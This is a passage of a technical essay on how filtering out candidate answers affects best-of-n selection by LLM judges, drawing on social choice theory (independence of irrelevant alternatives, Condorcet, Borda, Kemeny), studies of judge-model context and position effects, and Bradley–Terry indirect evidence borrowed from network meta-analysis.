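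The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to criteria. She argued that a criterion, unlike a voter who can change their mind, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so she saw no reason to require a method that works for every combination of rankings. Hurley was writing about moral values, and her objection is weaker for best-of-n because the designer has to choose one rule before seeing the answers, and the criteria may produce almost any combination of rankings over thousands of prompts.

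Some panels are safe because their judges disagree along a single scale. Suppose three judges disagree only about how long an answer should be. Each has an ideal length and likes answers less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters like this, majority votes always form a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. That favourite is a Condorcet winner, so under a rule that follows majority votes it still wins after losing answers are removed. A panel judging accuracy, clarity and completeness has no single scale like this.

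### What disappears with the candidate

| System | What the removal deletes | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Election | The candidate's place on each ballot | Every voter, and each voter's ranking of the others |
| Tournament | The candidate and its match results | The verdicts on other pairs |
| Self-consistency | The sample's vote, and its final answer if no other sample reached it | The other votes |
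| Single reward model | The candidate's score | The other scores |

In an election, a missing candidate's supporters can vote for someone else. If Condorcet's voters each vote only for their favourite, Paul gets 39 votes, Peter 31 and Jack 11. Without Jack, ten of his supporters go to Peter and one goes to Paul, which again gives Peter a 41–40 win. When a filter removes an answer from a tournament, its wins and losses drop out of the other answers' records, and there are no supporters to move to another answer.

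In a round robin, ranking by average win rate is the same as ranking by Borda score, because a candidate's Borda score, Young explains, equals the number of head-to-head votes it wins against all its rivals. Withdrawing Jack deletes his row and column from the table of head-to-head votes, just as deleting a removed answer's matches deletes its row and column from the table of match results. The spoiler examples for the Borda count therefore apply directly to average win rate.

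A knockout differs more from an election because it makes so few comparisons. Full ballots already contain a result for every pair of candidates, so officials can remove Jack and recount without asking the voters anything new. After a knockout, removing an answer may pair two others that were never compared, and the system then has to ask the judge to compare them.

Self-consistency is different again because each sample both supplies a candidate answer and counts as a vote for it. A final answer, such as 12 or 15, remains a candidate as long as at least one surviving sample reached it. Removing a sample is therefore most like a voter staying home. None of the three IIA conditions covers that, because they all assume that the voters, or the single chooser, stay the same.

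Missing voters can have strange effects under some rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 11 voters and a runoff between the two candidates with the most first places:

- Four voters rank A, B, C.
- Three rank B, C, A.
- One ranks C, A, B.
- Three rank C, B, A.

A and C reach the runoff, and C wins 7–4. If two of the first four voters stay home, B and C reach it instead, and B wins 5–4. The two absent voters prefer B to C, so they do better by not voting. Theorists call this the no-show paradox. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is vulnerable to it.

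Self-consistency avoids the paradox because each sample casts a single vote, so removing a vote can only hurt the answer it was for. Under plurality voting, a candidate who wins each of two districts also wins overall. Likewise, if the same answer is the most common among both the surviving and the removed samples, it is the most common in the whole pool. Ties aside, filtering can therefore change the result only when the most common answer among the removed samples differs from the most common among the survivors.

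### Fairness and estimation

Young gives two practical reasons for wanting IIA in an election. It prevents people from manipulating the result by putting forward extra options, and it lets voters choose sensibly among the available options without considering every other option that might have been there.

His example of manipulation has 100 voters, three serious options and three "red herrings". With only the serious options, the Borda order is B, A, C. Adding the red herrings reverses it to C, A, B, even though each red herring loses to every serious option by a majority. Borda reportedly answered complaints about manipulation by saying that he intended his method for honest people.

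Strategic entry is a smaller worry when one model writes all the candidates, since nobody is nominating answers to help or hurt a rival. It could matter if competing developers' models supplied the candidates, or if a user could word a prompt to fill the pool with weak decoys. Fairness to candidates doesn't obviously carry over, because no answer is entitled to win and the user's interest is in getting a good one.

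Condorcet thought of elections in a similar way. Young contrasts the modern view of voting, as a fair compromise between people who want different things, with the eighteenth-century view that voters are trying to identify the best option and sometimes make mistakes. Suppose 100 people choose between two options, one of which is better, and each person is independently right 60% of the time. If 55 choose A and 45 choose B, that result is about 58 times as likely if A is better as if B is. *Common voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) describes this view in general terms, treating each vote as a noisy perception of a correct outcome, which suits a judge model well.

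With three options, votes about the third can be evidence about the other two. In another of Condorcet's examples, 60 voters compare three policies, and Young supposes they are judging which reduces crime the most for its cost. More police beats longer prison sentences 33–27, longer sentences beat job training for ex-convicts 42–18, and training beats more police 35–25. Young finds the most likely ranking by counting, pair by pair, the votes that agree with each ranking. The order sentences, training, police has 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 votes. The next best, police, sentences, training, has 100.

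Suppose again that voters are right 60% of the time, and that all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. Based on the 33–27 vote alone, the odds are about 11 to 1 that police is better than sentences. Based on all three votes, the odds are about 5 to 1 that sentences is better. The difference comes from training, which lost heavily to sentences and beat police. If officials removed training from the list and discarded its results, they would choose police and probably be wrong.

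That calculation assumes that voters judge each pair independently and are equally accurate on all of them. Repeated verdicts from one judge model are unlikely to be independent, because the model may make the same mistake every time. Different judges come closer to independence, although their accuracy may vary. For a choice between two options, the best rule then weights each judge by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of being right. A judge who is right 90% of the time gets about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time.

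Condorcet gave the classic reply to this use of third options. He wrote that the Borda count "relies on irrelevant factors to form its judgments" and so is bound to lead to error. Peter beat Paul when voters compared the two directly, and Condorcet thought their opinions of Jack should have no bearing on that. The reply also has some force in best-of-n, because chance determines which other answers end up in the pool. A user might reasonably object that the choice between A and B shouldn't depend on whether the model also happened to write C.

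Whether Jack is relevant depends on how voters make mistakes. If they are equally accurate on every pair, as Condorcet assumed, Peter is most likely the best candidate as long as that accuracy is above about 51.5%. Below that, the direct vote between Peter and Paul is so unreliable that Paul's bigger win over Jack (69–12, against Peter's 60–21) outweighs it. *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) similarly notes that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option. In this election, though, 70% of the pairwise votes agree with the ranking Peter, Paul, Jack, so accuracy is probably well above the threshold.

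Under a Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a bigger gap in quality produces a more lopsided vote. Paul's bigger win over Jack then counts as evidence of strength, and the model ranks Paul first. A designer can tell which assumption better fits a given judge by testing whether its verdicts are more consistent when the answers differ more in quality.

Arrow's later defence of IIA, that society can't observe preferences about options that aren't feasible, doesn't help much here. The system has the full text of a removed answer and can have the judge compare it with any other answer. The political scientist Gerry Mackie made a similar point about the 2000 US presidential election. Voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, a third-party candidate, were as observable as their opinions of George W. Bush and Al Gore.

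### Local IIA

Some rules satisfy a weaker form of IIA. Condorcet's method of finding the most likely ranking, now usually called the Kemeny rule, satisfies what Young calls local independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that options that are consecutive in the final ranking keep their order when all other options are removed.

In the crime example, the ranking is sentences, training, police. Removing sentences from the top or police from the bottom leaves the other two in the same order. Removing training from the middle isn't covered, and it puts police ahead of sentences.

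This means that if a safety filter rejects the top answer, the second takes its place, and rejecting any number of answers from the bottom changes nothing. The winner can change unexpectedly only when the filter removes answers ranked between ones it keeps. Checking every possible ranking of sixteen answers is impractical, but a standard method that builds the ranking from smaller groups considers only 65,536 subsets.

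Ranked pairs also satisfies local IIA and is simpler to compute. It goes through the head-to-head results from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle. In the crime example, it accepts sentences over training and training over police, then rejects police over sentences, which gives the same ranking as the Kemeny rule. Young reports that only the Kemeny rule satisfies local IIA along with four standard conditions. Ranked pairs fails one of those four, which requires that when two groups of voters separately reach the same ranking, their combined votes produce it too.

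### Clones and lotteries

Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones, a condition about near-identical candidates, in 1987. A set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outside candidate between any of them. Adding or removing one clone, while at least one other remains, must not change any outside candidate's chance of winning. This matters for best-of-n because a model often writes almost the same answer several times.

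Average win rate fails this test. Suppose the pool contains A, B and B2, a copy of B with a clumsy and unsafe last paragraph. A beats each of B and B2 66% of the time, and B always beats B2. B's wins over B2 raise its average win rate to (0.34 + 1) / 2 = 0.67, so it narrowly beats A, which has 0.66. If the filter removes B2 first, A wins by 0.66 to 0.34.

Ranked pairs returns A in both cases. The Kemeny rule and counting wins can both fail the clone test with other sets of results, so local IIA doesn't guarantee independence of clones. Even ranked pairs offers limited protection against a filter, because independence of clones applies only while at least one copy remains, and a filter that rejects an answer for its content will often reject every copy.

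A maximal lottery, a method that Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s, deals with cycles by choosing at random. It gives each candidate a probability such that no rival, on average, gets more head-to-head votes than the lottery's pick. If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. In the crime example, it picks police 60% of the time, sentences 25% and training 15%. Against police, for instance, the lottery's pick loses by six votes 25% of the time and wins by ten votes 15% of the time, so its average margin is zero.

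Maximal lotteries are independent of clones, and researchers have used them as a target for training language models. They don't satisfy Luce's condition, since the lottery picks "police" every time once "training" is removed. But as long as there is only one maximal lottery, removing candidates that had no chance of winning leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The drawback is that two runs on the same pool, with the same verdicts, can return different answers.

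## Does a model judge change its mind when another answer is present?

A model judge's verdict on A against B can change when a third answer, C, is present, if the judge reads all three in the same prompt. The examples so far held that verdict fixed, so removing an answer could change the winner only through the rule that combined the verdicts, as in the knockout. Some selectors, such as *GenSelect*, instead show a model several answers at once, so removing one changes the prompt and may change how the model judges the others. If the judge compares A and B in a separate call, C isn't in the prompt and can't affect the verdict.

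### Adding a label to a list

The most careful test used short labels instead of full answers. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied Jev, a "typed decision model" from the company TypeSafe. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) defines this as a model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text.

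The texts were banking questions, other user requests and news stories, and the options were topic labels. For each text, the researchers took the right label and whichever wrong label Jev rated highest, then added a third label and measured how far the odds between the first two moved. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev.

The researchers measured the shift in log-odds, ln(P(right) / P(wrong)), in nats. A shift of 0.3 nats would turn a 70% chance into about 63% or 76%. Identical calls to Jev return slightly different probabilities, so the researchers ran every set of options twice and subtracted this noise. They looked at texts where both labels had at least a 5% chance. In the two main datasets, adding a label typically shifted the log-odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats, depending on the label, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 nats of noise.

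Adding an irrelevant news topic as a third label moved the log-odds between the other two by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, even though the topic got at most 0.1% of the probability. This couldn't happen if Jev scored each label separately and then scaled the scores to add up to 100%, because the third label would shrink both probabilities by the same factor. Rajput and colleagues infer that Jev reads the options together, though they didn't test the mechanism directly.

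The top choice changed less often. On the banking questions, adding a label that wasn't a paraphrase changed it 5% to 6% of the time, compared with about 1% for repeated identical calls. For texts where both original labels had at least a 5% chance, it changed 14% to 16% of the time. Close contests like these may be common in best-of-n, where one model writes all the answers.

The shift also grew with the length of the list.

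| Options in the list | Typical shift, unrelated labels added (nats) | Typical shift, related labels added (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

A shift of one nat would turn a 70% chance into 46% or 86%. Accuracy was much steadier. Jev was right about 85% of the time with either two or sixteen options, and 81% of the time with 255 options when the added labels were unrelated. So if a filter cut a list from sixteen options to four, Jev's top choice would probably be right about as often, but a probability threshold engineers had tuned on the longer list might no longer work.

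### Near-copies

Rajput and colleagues also added a paraphrase of the wrong label to see which label would lose probability to it. Luce's condition keeps the ratio between two options fixed, so it predicts that an exact copy of the wrong label would take probability from both labels in proportion to their shares. In elimination by aspects, a theory that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, a chooser narrows down the options by the features that distinguish them. A copy has the same features as the original, so the two would split the original's share and the right label would lose nothing.

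| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev before the addition | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Prediction from Luce's condition | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Prediction from elimination by aspects | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev after the addition | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Jev's result fell between the two predictions. The right label kept nearly all its probability, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the probability it split with the original wrong label. The odds of the right label over the original wrong one rose from 1.9:1 to 2.7:1.

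A near-copy can therefore make the original answer lose. Suppose B leads A by 55% to 45%, and a paraphrase of B takes a third of B's share. B falls to about 37% and A wins, but if a filter removes the paraphrase before the judge chooses, B wins. In the earlier round-robin example, a clumsy copy of B had the opposite effect, because B's easy wins over it raised B's average.

Labels that were only similar had weaker effects. A label resembling the wrong one shifted the odds towards the right one by an average of 0.10 nats. A label resembling the right one had an average effect of only 0.01 nats, but it typically moved the odds for an individual text by 0.26 to 0.31 nats in the main datasets. These shifts went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, so many judgements can change even when the average effect is small.

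### Decoys that can't win

An extra option can also help the option it resembles. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters and choose between short applicant profiles. One applicant for a nursing job had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while a rival had six and three. The researchers then added a decoy with two and five, who had less experience than the first applicant in both skills but more than the rival in patient care.

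Adding a decoy like this made the first applicant more likely to win in all six occupations tested, except when GPT-4 was hiring a mechanical engineer. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and people show it too. The result held when Valkanova and Yordanov averaged over all six orders of the applicants, and when they warned the models about decoys.

Some of their decoys were better qualified than one or both of the other applicants but ineligible because they had no work permit, which the job required. These decoys also tended to push the models towards the applicant they outclassed, though less consistently than inferior decoys did. This resembles leaving a removed answer in the judge's prompt with a note that it can't win.

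The two models are old and the profiles were only a few lines long, so the size of the effect may be different for current judges reading full answers. The direction is also hard to predict. A decoy helped the applicant it resembled, while a label resembling Jev's wrong answer made that answer less probable. So a designer can't assume, when correcting for a removed answer, that it always helps or always hurts the answers most like it.

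### Full answers

Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, ran an early test of whether removing an option changes how a model ranks the rest. They had five models rank the four options in multiple-choice questions, then removed one wrong option and asked for a new ranking. The rankings scored 65% to 81%, where 100% means that the other three options kept their order.

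In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on full answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several models' answers to each prompt. Two Llama 3 models ranked answers A, B and C, then A, B and D. The researchers counted how often the order of A and B reversed.

| Judge | Reversals with C or D last | Reversals with C or D first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
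| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

The third answer mattered more when the judge read it first. Jev's results were similar for paraphrases, which shifted the odds by 0.57 nats at the top of the list and 0.36 at the bottom. If a system has to show the judge an answer that can't win, putting it last is probably safer.

Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the order of A and B reversed when a judge ranked the same three answers twice, so the third answer may account for only some of the reversals.

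Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested on a larger scale whether a third answer takes votes mainly from answers like it. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judge models gave 138,400 verdicts, each picking the best of two or three answers. In the key test, the judge saw an answer from one model, an answer from a model outside its family, and a third answer. The third came either from a sibling of the first model, such as a newer version or a different size, or from an unrelated model of similar strength.

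With all prompts pooled, the sibling took votes mostly from the answer it resembled. It raised the log-odds of the outsider over that answer by 0.10, which would turn an even split into 52.5% to 47.5% in the outsider's favor. Within individual prompts, the shift was only 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.09.

Sibling models tend to do well on the same prompts, which could explain much of the difference. Suppose two siblings both write good code and bad poetry. The second would win most of its votes on coding prompts, where the first would otherwise have won, even if it took votes from every answer in proportion on each prompt. A safety filter acts on answers to a single prompt, so the smaller figure is more relevant. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2 still showed a clear shift of 0.12 within prompts. The other two judges showed no clear shift.

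This small average is compatible with the higher reversal rates in the Llama test because Bakshi and colleagues measured the net shift towards one answer, where opposite shifts would cancel, while Tripathi and colleagues counted every reversal.

None of these studies measures how often the winner changes when answers flagged by a safety filter are removed. A real filter may remove half the pool, and the removed answers may differ from the rest more than a randomly chosen answer would. Engineers could test this on their own systems, using pools whose winner passes the filter. They would also need to show the judge each whole pool twice to measure how often the winner changes by chance.

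### A different place in the prompt

Removing an answer also moves the later answers up a position, and many judges favour certain positions. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families compare pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order reversed 55.4% of the verdicts. Coin flips would have reversed half, so the judges must often have favoured a position.

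A judge with position bias could pick a different winner after an answer is removed, even if that answer's content had no effect on it. Jev had little position bias in the main datasets, and Rajput and colleagues balanced the order of the labels, so position doesn't explain Jev's shifts.

The usual remedy is to repeat the judgement with the answers in several different orders and combine the results. Three answers have only six possible orders, but eight have 40,320. Instead of trying them all, a system can rotate the list so that each answer takes each place once, as Bakshi and colleagues did with three answers. With eight answers, that requires eight calls.

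### Cycles in pairwise comparisons

When the judge reads only two answers at a time, removing a third can't change its verdict on those two. The removal can still change the winner if the verdicts form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so tournament designers need to know how common cycles are. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo on answers to a varied set of instructions. Tripathi and colleagues tested the Llama 3 models, and Guan and Du tested GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three studies used full answers.

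| Judge | Groups of three with non-transitive verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 4–11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3–7% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much better than guessing, since a judge that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when all three answers came from models of similar ability. This could be a problem for best-of-n, where one model usually writes every candidate.

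Position bias explains some of the cycles. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the order of the answers affected at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of the instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when it picked the same winner in both orders. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applied different criteria to different pairs. Asking a judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles, as did allowing ties. Giving it a checklist helped slightly.

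A pool of eight answers contains 56 groups of three, so at Guan and Du's rates between one and six of those groups would have non-transitive verdicts. Many of these would not affect the result, because the pool would still have a Condorcet winner, an answer that beats each of the others. Plain mistakes were more common in their tests. The panel of judges failed to prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one 8% to 22% of the time.

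The choice of bracket made little difference to accuracy in Guan and Du's tests. It mattered more on their one open-ended task, which was to suggest a good chess move. A chess program scored the chosen moves in pawns, and with moves from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average score ranged from 0.133 to 0.206 across five random brackets. That spread is about two-thirds of the tournament's advantage over having the same judges approve or reject each answer separately. Chat answers are often open-ended too, so accuracy on maths problems may understate how much the bracket matters for them.

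Some systems compare every answer with one fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models by their results against a single opponent, using each model as the opponent in turn. On average, two of these rankings put only 61% of the models in the same place. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found that the choice of opponent affected results as much as the choice of judge, and often more. A filter that removes the fixed opponent could therefore change the ranking.

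### Judging each answer alone

A designer can avoid all of these effects by having the model judge each answer on its own. Rajput and colleagues tried this with Jev by asking a separate yes/no question about each label and picking the label with the highest probability of "yes". Adding other labels then had almost no effect, with shifts of at most 0.02 nats. But this method picked the right label 8.7 percentage points less often than choosing from the list. With 128 labels, it was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 84.9% for choosing from the list.

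The size of the loss depends on the model and the number of options. The study also tested Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option independently. On a set of harder texts, Kev-4B did slightly better than Jev with two labels (74.7% against 72.9%) and worse with 255, most of them unrelated (57.8% against 62.7%). Most best-of-n pools are closer in size to two than to 255.

Tests on labels may also exaggerate the benefit of comparison, since many of the 77 banking labels differ only slightly. With full answers, Landesberg's judge did much better when it compared them directly, but grading each answer separately worked better in the tests on maths proofs.

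Separate scoring is also less sensitive to style. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer in a pair to make it more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers, and in 9% when it scored them separately. Reward models usually score each answer separately. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that five of the nine tests in CALM, a set of bias tests for judges, therefore don't apply to reward models, because those tests change the order of the responses or refer to them by label.

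Other designers want judgements to depend on the whole set. *Jeva* (2026) presents a decision model that considers all the options before scoring any, so that its preferences can change with the list. This may improve its choices, but a removed answer would, by design, affect the scores of the remaining answers.

### Shared prompts and separate calls

How a removed answer affects the judge depends on whether its text is in the prompt. If the system shows the judge the whole pool and asks for the best answer, removed answers can bias its judgment of the remaining ones. A removed answer may also contain text that sways the judge regardless of quality, as citation-style formatting did in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026). The hiring tests suggest that marking the answer as ineligible wouldn't reliably prevent this. The simplest precaution is to leave removed answers out of any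 prompt where the judge chooses among the rest.

The system can still compare removed answers with survivors in separate calls. Suppose the judge compares C, a removed answer, with B in one call and A with B in another. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the first comparison can't affect the second unless the system passes information between them. C's text might still distort the verdict between C and B, but not the one between A and B.

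Jev can also handle questions separately within a single call. Rajput and colleagues added up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions to a call that asked for a choice between two labels, and the average probability of the right label changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. TypeSafe designed the interface to answer each question without access to the answers to the others. An ordinary chat model doesn't separate comparisons in the same prompt this way, so engineers should give each comparison its own call.

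Separate calls don't isolate comparisons if the system carries text from one call to the next. A judge that works through a tournament in one long conversation has every earlier answer in its context. A summary can have a similar effect, as when the AI co-scientist's meta-review agent passes patterns from earlier debates to the other components. Each comparison therefore needs a fresh prompt that contains only the instructions, the user's request and the two answers.

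With that arrangement, C's result against B can affect the choice between A and B only if the selection rule counts it. The designer can store the result and decide separately whether it is good enough evidence to use.

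## Do comparisons with a removed answer help rank the rest?

Comparisons with a removed answer can help rank the remaining ones if the judge's verdicts roughly follow a Bradley–Terry model. If A beats a removed answer C more often than B does, that is some evidence that A is better than B, even though the system can't return C. This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison of A and B, and it can mislead when the verdicts on C depend on whatever made the filter reject it. Comparisons the system has already made are often worth using, but it is less often worth making new ones.

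### Direct and indirect evidence

Under a Bradley–Terry model, dividing A's odds against C by B's odds against C gives A's odds against B, because C's strength cancels out:

odds of A over B = (odds of A over C) / (odds of B over C)

If A beats C at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat B at 4/2, or 2 to 1, even if the judge has never compared A with B. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, which turns this division into a subtraction. Log-odds of 0 mean an even match, and positive log-odds of A over B favour A.

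Medical researchers use the same reasoning when trials have tested two drugs against a placebo but not against each other. *Network Meta-Analysis* (Davies and Galla, 2022) describes how they combine this indirect evidence with any direct trials. These methods carry over fairly easily to judge models, with answers in place of treatments.

### The link to electrical resistance

Comparisons with C help to the extent that they reduce the variance of the estimate, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if the judge repeated all its comparisons. (The standard error is the square root of the variance.) If A beats B with probability p, the log-odds estimated from m comparisons have a variance of about 1 / (m × p × (1 − p)). Twenty comparisons between evenly matched answers give a variance of about 0.2.

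Variances combine like electrical resistances. If each candidate is a junction in a circuit, and each compared pair is a resistor whose resistance is that pair's variance, then the variance of the combined estimate for A against B is the effective resistance between A and B. This is the resistance of a single resistor that could replace the whole circuit between them.

Suppose A, B and C are evenly matched and the judge compares each pair equally often, so every pair has the same variance v.

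1. The direct path from A to B has resistance v.
2. The path through C has two resistors in a row. Their resistances add up to 2v.
3. For paths side by side, the reciprocals add. That gives 1/v + 1/(2v) = 3/(2v), so the effective resistance is 2v/3.

Keeping C therefore cuts the variance of the A–B estimate by one third. Each additional removed candidate of this kind adds another path of resistance 2v, so keeping k of them leaves 2/(2 + k) of the original variance. Keeping two leaves half, and keeping six leaves a quarter.

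The circuit also gives the weight of each piece of evidence. In *Network meta-analysis and random walks*, Davies, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2021) treat evidence as a flow from A to B, where the share that takes each path is that path's weight. If C is the only other answer, two thirds of the flow goes directly from A to B and one third goes through C. In a pool of sixteen evenly matched answers, only an eighth of the weight comes from comparing A with B directly, and each of the other fourteen answers contributes a sixteenth.

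Most of those fourteen may be survivors, which limits how much the removed answers can help. If the filter removes four of the sixteen, keeping their comparisons cuts the variance by 25% relative to using the survivors' comparisons alone. With one comparison per pair, the standard error falls from about 0.82 to 0.71. If one survivor wins 73% of direct comparisons with another, the chance of ranking the two correctly rises from roughly 89% to 92%.

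Several papers prove versions of the resistance result. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that the error in estimated strengths scales with the square root of resistance given many comparisons per pair, and that no method can do much better. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) proves a similar result for each pair of items under the standard maximum-likelihood fit, which picks the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) extends the theory to very uneven patterns of comparison.

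Han and colleagues also restate Rayleigh's monotonicity principle, under which adding a connection to a circuit never raises the resistance between two points. So if the Bradley–Terry model is right and the verdicts are independent, extra comparisons with C can't make the A–B estimate less precise. All these results assume large amounts of data, and the percentages above are approximate when each pair has one verdict.

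### An example with 20 comparisons per pair

Suppose A beats B in 9 of 20 comparisons, A beats C in 18 of 20, and B beats C in 12 of 20. These are the win rates from the earlier round robin in which removing C changed the winner from A to B. With w wins and l losses, the estimated log-odds are ln(w/l), with variance 1/w + 1/l.

| Evidence | Log-odds of A over B | Standard error | Implied chance that A beats B |
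|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: ln(9/11) | −0.20 | 0.45 | 45% |
| Indirect: ln(18/2) − ln(12/8) | +1.79 | 0.87 | 86% |
| Weighted together | +0.22 | 0.40 | 55% |

The last row weights each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance, which gives the direct evidence 79% of the weight and the indirect evidence 21%. The indirect evidence points so strongly towards A that it still changes the favourite from B to A. A maximum-likelihood fit to all 60 comparisons gives +0.29 and also ranks A first.

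Neither lead is large compared with its standard error. If a designer has no prior reason to prefer either answer, the direct comparisons alone imply a probability of about 67% that B is better. Adding the comparisons with C changes this to a probability of about 71% that A is better.

### Checking whether the two kinds of evidence agree

If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the direct and indirect estimates should differ only by chance. They differ by 1.99, with a standard error of √(0.45² + 0.87²), or 0.98. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. The gap may come from chance in the judge's verdicts, or the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for these three answers.

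*A Primer on Network Meta-Analysis for Dental Research* argues that indirect evidence consists of direct comparisons, so anyone who rejects it must explain why the A–C and B–C results are less trustworthy than the A–B results. In medicine, the trials that supply the indirect evidence are sometimes the better ones. With a safety filter, there is some reason to suspect the A–C and B–C results, because the filter rejected something in C but nothing in A or B.

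If we treat the judge's long-run verdict on A against B as the truth, using C may make the estimate more accurate. Adding this indirect evidence reduces variance but introduces a bias that grows with δ, the gap between direct and indirect evidence that would remain after unlimited comparisons. The expected squared error falls only if δ is smaller than the standard error of the observed gap.

In the example, that standard error is 0.98. Chance adds 0.98² to the expected square of the gap, so a simple estimate of δ² is 1.99² − 0.98², or about 3. That makes δ about 1.7. On that estimate, the system should ignore C's results and either keep B as the favourite or compare A with B more times. More comparisons shrink the standard error but not δ, so indirect evidence helps most when comparisons are scarce.

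A single group of three answers gives a weak test. With the standard errors in the example, a test at the usual 5% level would miss a real gap of 1 more than four times in five. Repeating the test over many prompts makes it much stronger. If the model holds and there are enough comparisons per pair, the squared gap divided by its variance should average about 1. Engineers can then compare this average between groups where the filter removed C and groups where it accepted C. A higher average where the filter removed C would suggest that removed answers are worse evidence than other answers.

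Song, Xiong and colleagues (2011) ran this kind of check on 112 networks of medical trials in *Inconsistency between direct and indirect comparisons of competing interventions*. Direct and indirect comparisons differed by a statistically significant amount in 16 networks (14%), when chance alone would produce about 5%. Such differences were more common when there were fewer trials and when the outcome was a subjective assessment. A judge's preference is subjective too, but medical trials also differ in their patients and methods, so the 14% may not apply to a judge's comparisons of answers. Song and colleagues recommend combining direct and indirect evidence only after checking that they are consistent.

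The standard errors may also be too small, because one judge's repeated verdicts on a pair are unlikely to be independent. Twenty calls to the same judge may be closer to one independent verdict than to twenty. *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* (Mills, Ghement and colleagues, 2011) simulated a similar problem in medicine, where one side of an indirect comparison rested on a single trial. When results varied a lot between trials, 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 74% of the time.

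### When C lost because it was unsafe

An error that affects C equally against every opponent does no harm. If the judge marks C down by the same amount against A and against B, the subtraction removes the error.

Comparisons with a removed answer can mislead when the penalty depends on the opponent. Suppose A opens with a long safety warning and B gives a short, plain answer. Next to C, which contains dangerous instructions, the warning makes A look more responsible, so A beats C 90% of the time while B beats C only 60% of the time. When the judge compares A with B, both are safe and the warning is merely tedious, so B wins slightly more often. This would produce exactly the results in the worked example, and B would be the better answer to return, because A's large margin over C reflects safety, which the filter has already dealt with.

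A judge's preference can also have little to do with safety. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians choose between two answers to each medical question and rate both on several criteria. Across 5,162 comparisons with harmlessness ratings, clinicians rated the chosen answer more harmless than the rejected one in 54% of cases, equally harmless in 42%, and less harmless in 4%.

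Most of that 46% is ties, and some ties may be between two safe answers, so the figure doesn't show that clinicians ignored safety. Elhassan and colleagues also tested how well different features predicted the choices, using a measure where 0 means the features don't help. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.59, slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.55. All the features together, including whether an answer refused or referred the patient elsewhere, scored only 0.73, so the two groups overlap a good deal, and clearer answers were often more accurate.

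These were human experts, and a judge model may weigh safety differently. But the study makes it plausible that a judge could compare C with A and B mainly on clarity and completeness, even if the filter rejected C as unsafe. C's results would then be useful for ranking A and B. A designer can't tell from the rejection alone whether the judge compared them this way. Asking the judge to ignore safety may help, though warning models about decoys didn't remove the decoy effect in Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring tests.

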